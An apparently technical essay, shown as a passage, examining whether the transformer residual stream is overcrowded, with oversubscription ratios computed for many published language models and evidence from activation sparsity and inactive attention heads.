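# How crowded is the residual stream? Its width against the number of components that write to it

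## The residual stream and the claim that it is overcrowded

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, keeping a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds its output to this list, and later layers take their input from it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Its width, $d$, is the number of entries, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones.

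The components that write to the stream have far more outputs in total than the stream has entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) concludes that space in the stream should be in very high demand. A stronger version of the claim is that the stream is a heavily oversubscribed bottleneck. Whether that is right depends on what the components write, how many signals the stream's $d$ entries can hold, and how much overlapping signals interfere with each other.

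### The parts of a transformer block

The layout below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). A model begins with an embedding, a table with one vector of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for the current token is the initial state of the stream. This vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

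Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. It multiplies the stream vector at each of those positions by a matrix $W_V$, which reduces the vector from $d$ numbers to a much smaller $d_h$ (often 64 or 128), and averages the results using the weights. A second matrix, $W_O$, expands that average back to $d$ numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position $i$. Since $W_O$ has only $d_h$ columns, the head can write along only $d_h$ independent directions, whatever its input.

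The MLP processes each position separately and is made up of neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes each neuron as having one read direction and one write direction, both vectors of length $d$. The neuron's activation is the dot product of its read direction with the stream, passed through a nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies its write direction by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

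One equation covers everything a block adds at position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{after}} - x_i^{\text{before}} \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{d_h} z_{h,c}\,o_{h,c} \;+\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m\,w_m$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $M$ is the number of neurons. The vectors $o_{h,c}$ are the columns of head $h$'s matrix $W_O$, and $w_m$ is neuron $m$'s write direction. Training fixes these vectors, while the numbers $z_{h,c}$ (the head's averaged values) and $n_m$ (the neuron's activation) change from token to token. Attention is often described as stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same answer as running the heads separately and adding their outputs.

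In a common design, $H \times d_h$ equals $d$ and $M$ equals $4d$. Each block then adds $5d$ fixed vectors, in varying amounts, to a vector with $d$ entries.

### Reading, writing and what the stream does not do

"Read" and "write" are shorthand for matrix multiplications. The stream itself does no processing. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. A contribution stays in that sum unless a later component adds its negative, which Janiak reports that some heads in a four-layer model do, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components, across layers and across positions.

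People often call the stream linear. Components write to it by exact addition, but reading from it is nonlinear because current models normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Normalising rescales the vector to a standard length, so a large contribution from one component shrinks every other contribution at the next read. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* also points out that adding a vector $v$ at one layer does not simply change the stream ten layers later by $v$, because the layers in between respond nonlinearly to $v$ and add different things. According to that note, the architecture guarantees little beyond additive updates.

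The objection seems correct, but it weakens the overcrowding claim only a little, since that claim requires only that many outputs are added to the same $d$ numbers and that each component that reads them starts with a projection of them. It is a bigger problem for any attempt to work out from the weights alone how much crowding harms the model, because the nonlinear step after the projection can suppress or magnify a small error.

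### Why there are no built-in axes

It is tempting to picture the stream as $d$ labelled slots, some full and some empty. In the mathematics of the architecture the slots have no special status. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. Take any rotation $Q$ of the $d$-dimensional space and replace the stream vector $x$ by $Qx$. Replace each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. A neuron now receives

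$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

exactly what it received before. Its output comes out rotated by $Q$, as does the vector it joins, so the whole sum rotates together and the model's predictions stay the same.

Normalisation can break this rotational symmetry, depending on the type. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so this division preserves the symmetry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction whose entries are all equal. Moving that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices restores the symmetry.

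Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. The loss (the model's average prediction error) was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by less than retraining the model from a different random start does. Yet in a typical layer of the same kind of model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values on at least some tokens. When the researchers trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, these performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream's own coordinates.

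They provisionally blamed Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

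A signal in the residual stream can lie along any direction, and a single signal usually affects nearly all the coordinates. Counting the active coordinates is therefore a poor way to measure how much of the space is used.

### The 2021 passage

Elhage and colleagues compare the number of neurons with the number of dimensions in the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 MLP layers therefore have $25 \times 4 = 100$ neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the last 25 have another 100. The earlier neurons can influence the later ones only through the $d$ numbers in the stream at that point. Elhage and colleagues describe the neurons as "somehow communicating in superposition", meaning along directions that overlap.

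The oversubscription ratio, $R$, is the total output dimensions of all components that write to the stream up to a given layer, divided by the stream's width, $d$. The passage's figure of 100 counts only neurons. Including attention heads of the usual size would bring $R$ at layer 25 to 125.

The researchers introduced the term "bottleneck activations" for a set of values that sits between two others and has fewer dimensions than either. The stream is already a bottleneck between two neighbouring MLP layers, with a quarter as many dimensions as either. They thought the real case was much more extreme, because the stream may carry different information between many pairs of layers at once.

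The virtual weight between an early neuron and a late one is the dot product of the first neuron's write direction with the second's read direction. It measures how strongly the early neuron feeds the late one through the stream. With $d = 768$, the width of the small version of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), the 50-layer example would have 76,800 early neurons, 76,800 late ones, and about 5.9 billion virtual weights between them. All of these weights come from two matrices with about 118 million entries in total, so training can't set them all independently.

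The passage predicts crowding rather than measuring it, saying that "we should expect" high demand. It warns that the stream would be unusually hard to interpret directly and recommends studying the virtual weights instead. It also reports some evidence against crowding. In models with a large $d$, the embedding and unembedding mostly occupied a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of the stream free for the layers in between.

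### The claim as an argument

The passage states a count and an expectation. To get from one to the other takes some intermediate steps that it mostly leaves implicit. Spelled out, and with the stronger conclusion that the stream is full, the argument runs:

1. The writers have far more output dimensions than the stream has.
2. Their outputs carry distinct signals that later layers need.
3. So the signals must share dimensions.
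4. Sharing causes errors when a later layer reads a signal.
5. So bandwidth is scarce, and trained models use the stream densely.

Each step can fail separately. Nobody disputes the count for standard designs, since it is simple arithmetic. But a write direction exists in the weights whether or not anything writes along it. A neuron with zero activation on the current token adds nothing to the stream. Two neurons with the same write direction contribute to a single signal, and an output that no later component reads has no effect on the prediction. So $R$ could be 100 even if there are far fewer distinct, useful signals than write directions.

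Signals have to overlap only if there are more of them than dimensions, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the 76,800 early neurons in the example produced only 500 distinct signals, each could have its own perpendicular direction within 768 dimensions, but if they produced 5,000, some would have to overlap.

Overlap need not produce much error. Suppose one writer adds an amount $a$ along a unit vector $u$, and another adds $b$ along a unit vector $v$. A component that reads along $u$ receives $a + b\,(u \cdot v)$. The second term is the error, which is zero on any token where $b$ is zero and small wherever $u$ and $v$ are close to perpendicular. A model could therefore pack many signals into shared space with little error, provided that few of them are active together.

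The conclusion claims both that bandwidth is scarce and that it is densely used, and one can be true without the other. Bandwidth is scarce if a model would predict better with more of it, and densely used if the trained model's activations spread over most of the available directions. A model might spread its activations over every direction and still predict almost as well with a narrower stream, or it might leave directions empty because training never led it to use them.

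### Three meanings of bandwidth

Much of the disagreement about crowding comes from the word "bandwidth", which researchers use for different quantities.

The simplest meaning of bandwidth is the number of dimensions. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generating models, defines residual-stream bandwidth as the width of the state that persists from layer to layer. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, call the stream a memory bus, after the shared wiring that carries data inside a computer, and treat its size as something a designer can scale. In this sense, the bandwidth of an ordinary transformer is $d$, and the 2021 ratio compares quantities of the same kind.

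A second quantity is the number of features that later layers can read, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction. This number can be far larger than $d$. Wang notes that the stream can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and compares it to a wide radio band with room for millions of channels that barely interfere. This is almost the opposite of the 2021 picture of the same architecture. But Wang is counting directions that could exist, which leaves open how many a later layer can distinguish on one token when several are active.

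The third unit is the bit. If a computer stores each of 768 numbers in 16 bits, the stream at one position can hold at most 12,288 bits. The number of features is only loosely related to the number of bits needed. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 features are active takes only about 205 bits, although 10,000 is 13 times the width. *Lost in Transmission* (2025) defines a language model's "effective bandwidth" in bits, but it is about how much information can pass from earlier token positions to later ones. That amount could be limited even if the stream at each position had plenty of room, because attention heads have to carry the information.

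The five-step argument changes units partway through. It starts by counting dimensions, but the errors it predicts are failures to read features. A ratio of 100 in dimensions therefore does not yet establish any shortage of readable features, and it is even weaker evidence about bits.

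## Counting output dimensions against width in published models

The first step of the argument, that the writers have far more output dimensions than the stream has, is arithmetic. It takes four numbers per layer: the number of heads, the size of each head, the number of MLP neurons and the width of the stream. After $l$ layers, the oversubscription ratio is

$$R_l \;=\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(H_i\,d_{h,i} + M_i\right)$$

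where layer $i$ has $H_i$ heads of size $d_{h,i}$ and $M_i$ neurons. The subscripts are there because some recent models have layers of different shapes. The formula leaves out the embedding, which writes once before the first layer. Treating it as one more writer with $d$ output dimensions would add 1 to the total.

### Why width cancels

The designers of the first transformer divided the width equally among the heads, so that each head had size $d/H$ and the head outputs summed to $d$. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, describe this as the standard rule of thumb, which keeps the number of attention parameters the same however many heads there are. The MLP had a standard size too. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it always has $4d$ neurons, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). With both conventions in place,

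$$R_l = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{l}(d + 4d) = 5l, \qquad R_L = 5L$$

for a model with $L$ layers. The width has dropped out. A wider model of the same shape has proportionally more head outputs and more neurons, so the ratio depends on depth alone.

All six models in DeepMind's Gopher family, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), have this shape. The models with 117 million and 417 million parameters both have 12 layers and $R = 60$, though one is 768 wide and the other 1,536. Gopher itself has 80 layers and a width of 16,384, which gives $R = 400$.

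GPT-2 small also has 12 layers and a width of 768, according to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), so its $R$ is also 60. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its $R$ is 480. GPT-2 small has 46,080 output dimensions and GPT-3 has about 5.9 million, or 128 times as many. GPT-3's stream is 16 times as wide, so its $R$ is eight times as large.

The figure of 100 from Elhage and colleagues leaves out the heads. With them, the ratio $R$ in their 50-layer example is 125 halfway through and 250 at the end. The halfway figure is more useful for a claim about communication between layers, because the number of pairs of one earlier output dimension and one later one is proportional to $l(L-l)$, which is largest at $l = L/2$. $R$ is largest after the last layer, but only the unembedding is left to read the stream at that point.

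Since depth alone sets the ratio, two models of about the same size can have very different values. *mGPT* (2022) compares a GPT-2 design with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, for which $R = 240$, to a GPT-3 design with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, for which $R = 120$. OpenAI's table lists 24 heads of size 128 for the GPT-3 model, which would make the head outputs sum to 3,072 and raise $R$ to 132. But weights of that shape would come to 1.41 billion parameters before the embedding, and the same table gives a total of 1.3 billion. Sixteen heads of size 128 would be consistent with that total.

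### Gated MLPs and larger attention layers

Most current models depart from the classic shape in both terms of the sum.

A gated MLP gives each neuron two read directions. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each, passes one result through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other. It still has one write direction, so gating by itself doesn't change how a neuron counts towards $R$. But each direction has $d$ entries, so a gated neuron has $3d$ parameters, compared with $2d$ for an ordinary one. An ordinary MLP with $4d$ neurons has $8d^2$ parameters, and a gated MLP with the same number of parameters has only $8d/3$ neurons. Including the $d$ output dimensions of the heads, that would lower each layer's contribution to $R$ from 5 to about 3.7.

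The models in *Predictable Scale* (2025) stay close to this budget, with MLPs between 2.6 and 2.7 times as wide as the stream. Meta's Llama 3 models have proportionally wider MLPs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version has 14,336 neurons per layer and a stream width of 4,096, a factor of 3.5, while the 405-billion-parameter version has 53,248 neurons per layer and a width of 16,384, a factor of 3.25. Each layer therefore adds 4.5 to $R$ in the smaller model and 4.25 in the larger one.

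Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is similar. It has 80 layers with 29,568 neurons each, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), and 64 heads of size 128, according to *QiMeng-Attention* (2025). A width of 8,192 would give the model about 72 billion parameters, including the embedding and unembedding. At that width, each layer adds 4.6 output dimensions for every dimension of the residual stream.

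Attention has moved in the opposite direction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued in 2020 that tying head size to $d/H$ was a mistake. They proved that a head smaller than the length of the input cannot produce every possible pattern of attention weights. In BERT, a Google model with a width of 1,024, adding heads made each head smaller and eventually made the model worse. Its score on a question-answering test fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.5 with 32. They recommended choosing the head size separately, which lets the heads' combined output dimensions exceed $d$. In one experiment they gave a model of width 256 up to 70 heads of size 32. With 70 heads, attention alone has 8.75 times as many output dimensions per layer as the model's width.

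Several recent models have more head outputs than the stream has dimensions, though by a smaller margin. Both open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have 64 heads of size 64, or 4,096 outputs, on a stream of width 2,880. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that the attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B have 24 heads of size 256, or 6,144 outputs, on a width of 5,120.

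The formula needs its subscripts for Google's Gemma 4 31B because head size varies between layers. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives a width of 5,376 and 60 layers, each with 32 heads. In 50 layers, which attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, the heads have size 256 and their outputs sum to 8,192. In the other 10, which attend to the whole input, they have size 512 and sum to 16,384. Attention therefore adds 1.5 to $R$ in most layers and 3.0 in every sixth one, for a total of 107. A gated MLP with about 21,500 neurons, four times the width, would account for most of the remaining parameters in each layer. That would add about 240, so $R$ is roughly 350. Only the MLP part of this total is an estimate.

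Grouped-query attention does not lower the count. In Llama 3.1 405B, 128 heads share eight sets of values, the vectors that heads average over earlier positions. Each head still computes its own weights, forms its own average and writes along its own 128 columns of $W_O$, so the count remains $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$. But each position supplies only $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ numbers for the heads to average. If every head at a token put all its weight on the same position, the layer could write to that token along at most 1,024 independent directions. This limit does not apply when heads spread their attention differently over many positions, because their averages can then differ.

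### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two values of $R$. The stored ratio includes the neurons of every expert, since they all have write directions in the weights. The active ratio includes only the neurons of the experts that run on a given token, since the others add nothing to the stream at that token.

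The two differ enormously. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Every layer has 128 heads of size 128. The first three layers have ordinary MLPs with 18,432 neurons, a figure given in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The other 58 each have 256 experts that the router can choose from and one shared expert that always runs, all with 2,048 neurons. The router picks eight, so nine experts run on each token. The count goes as follows:

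- Heads: $61 \times 128 \times 128 = 999{,}424$
- Ordinary MLPs: $3 \times 18{,}432 = 55{,}296$
- Experts, stored: $58 \times 257 \times 2{,}048 = 30{,}527{,}488$
- Experts, active: $58 \times 9 \times 2{,}048 = 1{,}069{,}056$

$$R_{\text{stored}} = \frac{999{,}424 + 55{,}296 + 30{,}527{,}488}{7{,}168} = 4{,}406$$

$$R_{\text{active}} = \frac{999{,}424 + 55{,}296 + 1{,}069{,}056}{7{,}168} \approx 296$$

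This leaves out a small extra module that DeepSeek uses in training to predict one token further ahead and can discard afterwards.

Nine experts of 2,048 neurons have 18,432 in total, the same as each ordinary MLP in the first three layers. The sizes also match in DeepSeek-V2. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) gives its first layer 12,288 neurons and its later layers eight experts of 1,536 running on each token, which also total 12,288. So on a single token, either model writes to the stream with as many neurons as an ordinary model with MLPs of that size. Across many tokens, a later layer may have to handle the output of any of the experts.

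The gpt-oss models are the easiest to compare with each other because they share a width, a head count and a head size. The model card doesn't list the size of an expert, but it can be calculated from the parameter counts. The larger model has 114.71 billion MLP parameters in 36 layers of 128 experts, or about 24.9 million per expert. At $3 \times 2{,}880$ parameters per gated neuron, that is 2,880 neurons, the same as the width, so each stored expert adds exactly 1 to $R$. The larger model has 1.5 times as many layers as the smaller (36 against 24), and its active ratio is also 1.5 times as large (195 against 130). Its stored ratio is almost six times as large because it also has four times as many experts in each layer.

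### When the stream is more than one vector

Width is also harder to define in the newest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, whose residual stream is four vectors of length $d$ per token. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the four, also of length $d$, and adds its output to all four in varying proportions. Between layers, a small matrix mixes the four vectors. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that in Flash this matrix stays close to the identity, so each vector passes through nearly unchanged.

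Dividing $R$ by $4d$ better measures how much room the writers share, because the stream stores $4d$ numbers between layers. But a single layer reads only $d$ numbers at once, so $d$ is the fairer divisor for what one reader can receive. In Flash, where $d$ is 4,096, the active ratio at the end is about 59 when divided by $4d$ and 237 when divided by $d$.

Attention in V4 can be counted in two ways. Flash has 64 heads of size 512, which give 32,768 outputs per layer, or eight times $d$. Multiplying all of these by one large output matrix would take a lot of compute, so DeepSeek splits the heads into eight groups, compresses each group's outputs to 1,024 numbers and uses a final matrix to turn the resulting 8,192 into the layer's output of 4,096. Only 8,192 write directions reach the stream, so attention adds 2 to the ratio per layer. Counting heads times head size would add 8 and make the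 active ratio about 495 instead of 237. The narrower count seems right, since $R$ is meant to compare the number of directions written to the stream with the stream's width.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the single running sum with one sum per block of layers. Its 93 layers form eight blocks, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). The model adds outputs in the usual way within a block, then keeps the finished sum as a separate vector. Later layers read a weighted combination of at most nine vectors: the finished block sums, the embedding and the current block's partial sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts this with retrieving earlier outputs from "one crowded running sum".

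The formula for $R$ doesn't apply directly to K3, because each sum collects the output of only about 12 layers. A layer still receives only 7,168 numbers after combining these sums. The gap between stored and active experts is also unusually wide. The router activates 16 of 896 experts on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

### The models side by side

In the table, head outputs and neurons are counted per layer. Where a cell has two numbers separated by a slash, the first is for all stored experts and the second is for those active on one token. Mid-depth means after half the layers, rounded down. For DeepSeek-V2 and V3, the neuron column covers the mixture-of-experts layers, but the ratios also include the ordinary MLPs. The ratios in both V4 rows use $d$ as the divisor. Dividing by the full stored stream instead would give a quarter of the values shown.

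| Model | $d$ | Layers | Head outputs | Neurons | $R$ at mid-depth | $R$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 30 | 60 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 12,288 | 49,152 | 240 | 480 |
| Gopher | 16,384 | 80 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 200 | 400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 72 | 144 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 268 | 536 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 8,192 | 29,568 | 184 | 369 |
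| Gemma 4 31B | 5,376 | 60 | 8,192 or 16,384 | about 21,500 | about 175 | about 350 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 24 | 4,096 | 92,160 / 11,520 | 401 / 65 | 802 / 130 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 4,096 | 368,640 / 11,520 | 2,330 / 98 | 4,659 / 195 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 5,120 | 60 | 16,384 | 248,832 / 12,288 | 1,508 / 168 | 3,062 / 336 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 16,384 | 526,336 / 18,432 | 2,059 / 146 | 4,406 / 296 |
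| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 (four vectors) | 43 | 8,192 | 526,336 / 14,336 | 2,741 / 116 | 5,612 / 237 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 (four vectors) | 61 | 16,384 | 1,182,720 / 21,504 | 5,019 / 159 | 10,204 / 322 |

The "thousands of times" in the overcrowding claim comes from the stored ratios. In V4-Pro, neurons in the experts make up about 99 percent of the stored total, and only seven of the 385 experts in each layer run on any given token.

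The active ratios have barely changed relative to depth. Divided by the number of layers, they range from 4.25 (Llama 3.1 405B) to about 5.8 (Gemma 4 31B), so every active ratio in the table is still within about 16 percent of $5L$. Gated MLPs tend to lower the figure and larger attention layers raise it, and the two changes have roughly offset each other. Llama 3.1 405B has no experts, but it has the highest active ratio in the table because it has the most layers.

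### How designers choose depth and width

$R$ follows depth closely, so it depends on how designers choose depth. OpenAI's researchers chose the exact dimensions of each GPT-3 model for computational efficiency and to spread the work evenly across GPUs. They cited earlier research that found loss to be fairly insensitive to these choices within a broad range. If that is right, designers can change $R$ considerably at a given model size with little effect on loss.

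*Predictable Scale* follows a stricter rule. All nine models listed there have a width of exactly 64 times the number of layers, from 16 layers at width 1,024 to 40 layers at width 2,560. A fixed proportion like this ties $R$ to model size. In the classic shape, a layer has $4d^2$ parameters in attention and $8d^2$ in the MLP. If designers set $d = aL$ for some constant $a$, the layers have $P = 12Ld^2 = 12a^2L^3$ parameters in total, and therefore

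$$R = 5L = 5\left(\frac{P}{12a^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Doubling $R$ takes eight times as many parameters. For GPT-3, with $a = 128$ and 175 billion parameters, the formula gives an $R$ of about 481, and the true value is 480. The *Predictable Scale* models have narrower MLPs, but their $R$ also grows as the cube root of the parameter count. If their head outputs sum to $d$, $R$ rises about 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest, from 59 to 149, while the parameter count excluding embeddings rises about 16-fold.

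The ratio of width to depth varies between developers. It is 64 in GPT-2 small, 80 in gpt-oss-120b, 128 in Llama 3.1 8B and 205 in Gopher. In the GPT-3 family it rises from 64 in the smallest model to 128 in the largest. Because the designers increased width faster than depth, $R$ grew more slowly than it would have at a fixed ratio of width to depth.

Lowering $R$ without removing any heads or neurons requires widening the stream, which in an ordinary transformer enlarges every weight matrix, because each has $d$ as one of its dimensions. Doubling the width alone would halve $R$, but Mak and Flanigan calculated that in a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium it would also double the number of parameters and increase the computation per example by about 94 percent. DeepSeek's four-vector stream avoids most of this increase because the layers stay $d$ wide. DeepSeek reports that it adds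 6.7 percent to the time of a training pipeline stage.

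## Does the count of writers measure the demand for bandwidth?

In the ratio $R$, every output dimension counts as a separate demand on the stream. That is fair only if the outputs carry distinct signals that later layers need, which is the second step of the argument.

### The case for counting every output

An MLP computes its $4d$ activations from only $d$ numbers, but across many inputs the activations can vary along all $4d$ dimensions because the neurons are nonlinear. If they were linear, each activation would be a weighted sum of the stream's entries, and any $d$ independent activations would determine the other $3d$. A neuron that outputs zero below a threshold is not, in general, a weighted sum of other neurons. Ferrando and colleagues add that applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own.

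There is a different reason to count attention heads. They copy from other positions, so they can add information that the stream at the current token did not contain. A later neuron can also respond to any earlier output unless the output's direction is exactly perpendicular to the neuron's input direction, which would make the virtual weight between them zero.

Some evidence also suggests that extra neurons do distinct work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fits the loss of models of different widths as a function of MLP width ($M$, as a multiple of a base size) and the number of neurons active on a token ($K$). The fitted loss is proportional to $M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$, so doubling the number of neurons lowers it by about 2.6 percent, while doubling the number active lowers it by about 1 percent. Extra neurons therefore help even when no more of them can be active at once, which would be odd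 if they were copies of each other. The benefit has limits, though, since 22.9 percent of neurons were almost never active at the largest width and the smallest $K$.

### Most neurons are inactive on any one token

In models that use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, most neurons have zero activation most of the time, so they write nothing. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted exact zeros in two models that use the square of ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7 percent of activations were zero, and this barely changed between batches of text. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share started near 50 percent and rose to 82 percent during training, although the training objective did not reward zeros.

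At Nemotron-H's rate, about 7 of the 100 early neurons per dimension in the 2021 example would be active. Training can make the number much lower. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active, or 16 percent. When they added a mild penalty on large activations, the average fell below 30, while mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. At that rate, about 0.5 of the 100 neurons per dimension would be active.

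In the same model, the most active token in a layer often activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. The first few tokens of a text and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated especially many neurons, while fragments of web links activated very few. If crowding does any harm, it should be worst on the tokens that activate the most neurons.

Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, and these almost never output an exact zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that one way of switching a model to ReLU during fine-tuning gave 80 percent zeros but left the model uncompetitive, although a modified training method largely fixed this.

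Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead imposed zeros by keeping the largest activations on each token and zeroing the rest. They looked for the largest share they could zero while the model kept 99 percent of its original accuracy. The last column below is the remaining share multiplied by the number of neurons per dimension.

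| Model | Neurons per dimension, per layer | Share removable | Neurons left per dimension, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.0 | 69% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0 | 74% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 52% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.4 | 66% | 1.9 |

This correction is much smaller than the one for ReLU models. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so by the last layer the remaining neurons still have about 64 outputs for every dimension of the stream, down from 248. It is also less certain, because the removed activations were small rather than zero, and a model can keep its benchmark score while getting worse at something else. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because their rule for choosing neurons is so simple. They found similar sparsity inside the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, so even the active ratio for such models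 includes many neurons that add little.

The best reply to these arguments is that different tokens activate different neurons, as Zhu and colleagues note. A layer might use only 30 neurons on each token but nearly all of its neurons over a long document, so later layers must be able to recognise any of their outputs. Sparsity lowers the number of signals in the stream at one time, but it lowers the number of different signals the stream must be able to carry only where neurons are dead and never write.

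### Heads that write almost nothing

A head has no off switch. Softmax makes its attention weights add up to one, so the head always outputs an average of something. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, where the vector they average (the value vector) is close to zero. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, give a simple bound. If the first token gets a weight of at least $1-\delta$ and its value vector has length at most $\varepsilon$, then

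$$\|\text{head output}\| \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta\,V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector at any other token.

They then compared the writes to the stream from heads that put more than 70 percent of their attention on the first token with those from heads that put less than 30 percent there. They divided the length of each head's write by the length of the stream vector entering the layer. Heads in the first group wrote substantially less in most layers, and their writes were less aligned with the attention layer's total output. The first two layers behaved differently, so the researchers left those layers unchanged in the next experiment.

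That experiment skipped about 60 percent of heads during text generation and replaced their outputs with zeros. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50.6 to 49.9, and the 70B version lost less than 0.1 points. Yi-9B lost 1.4 points on average, but its score on a passage-retrieval task fell from 59.5 to 50.5, so at least some of the skipped heads were useful. All heads ran normally on the prompt, so the result covers only what heads write at newly generated tokens.

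A stricter test gives a smaller number. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed heads in 14 models, chosen separately for each input. On average, they could remove a little over 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the original. Of the 12 ways they tried to pick the heads, the most reliable was to compare the length of a head's output with that of the other heads in its layer. Picking heads by their attention to the first token missed some that were just as inactive. They also cite earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of removing a single head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that is inactive on one kind of text may still use its directions on another.

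In the classic shape, each layer adds five outputs per dimension, and heads supply only one of them. Dropping 12 percent of the heads therefore lowers $R$ by about 2 percent. Heads make up a larger share of the count when inactive neurons are excluded. At Nemotron-H's rate of zeros, $4d$ neurons would supply about 0.3 active outputs per dimension, while the heads would still supply 1.

### Adding to a sum is different from sharing a dimension

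Suppose 100 neurons each detect a different sign that a passage is in French, such as an accent or a common article. All of them write along the same unit vector $u$, and each has an activation $n_m$ of 0 or 1. Together they add

$$\sum_{m=1}^{100} n_m u \;=\; \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{100} n_m\Big)u$$

to the stream. If 37 of them are active, the stream receives $37u$, and a later neuron that reads along $u$ gets the number 37. That is strong evidence of French, and the later neuron needs nothing else. $R$ counts 100 output dimensions here, but the signal occupies one. The contributions don't interfere with each other, because their sum is the signal.

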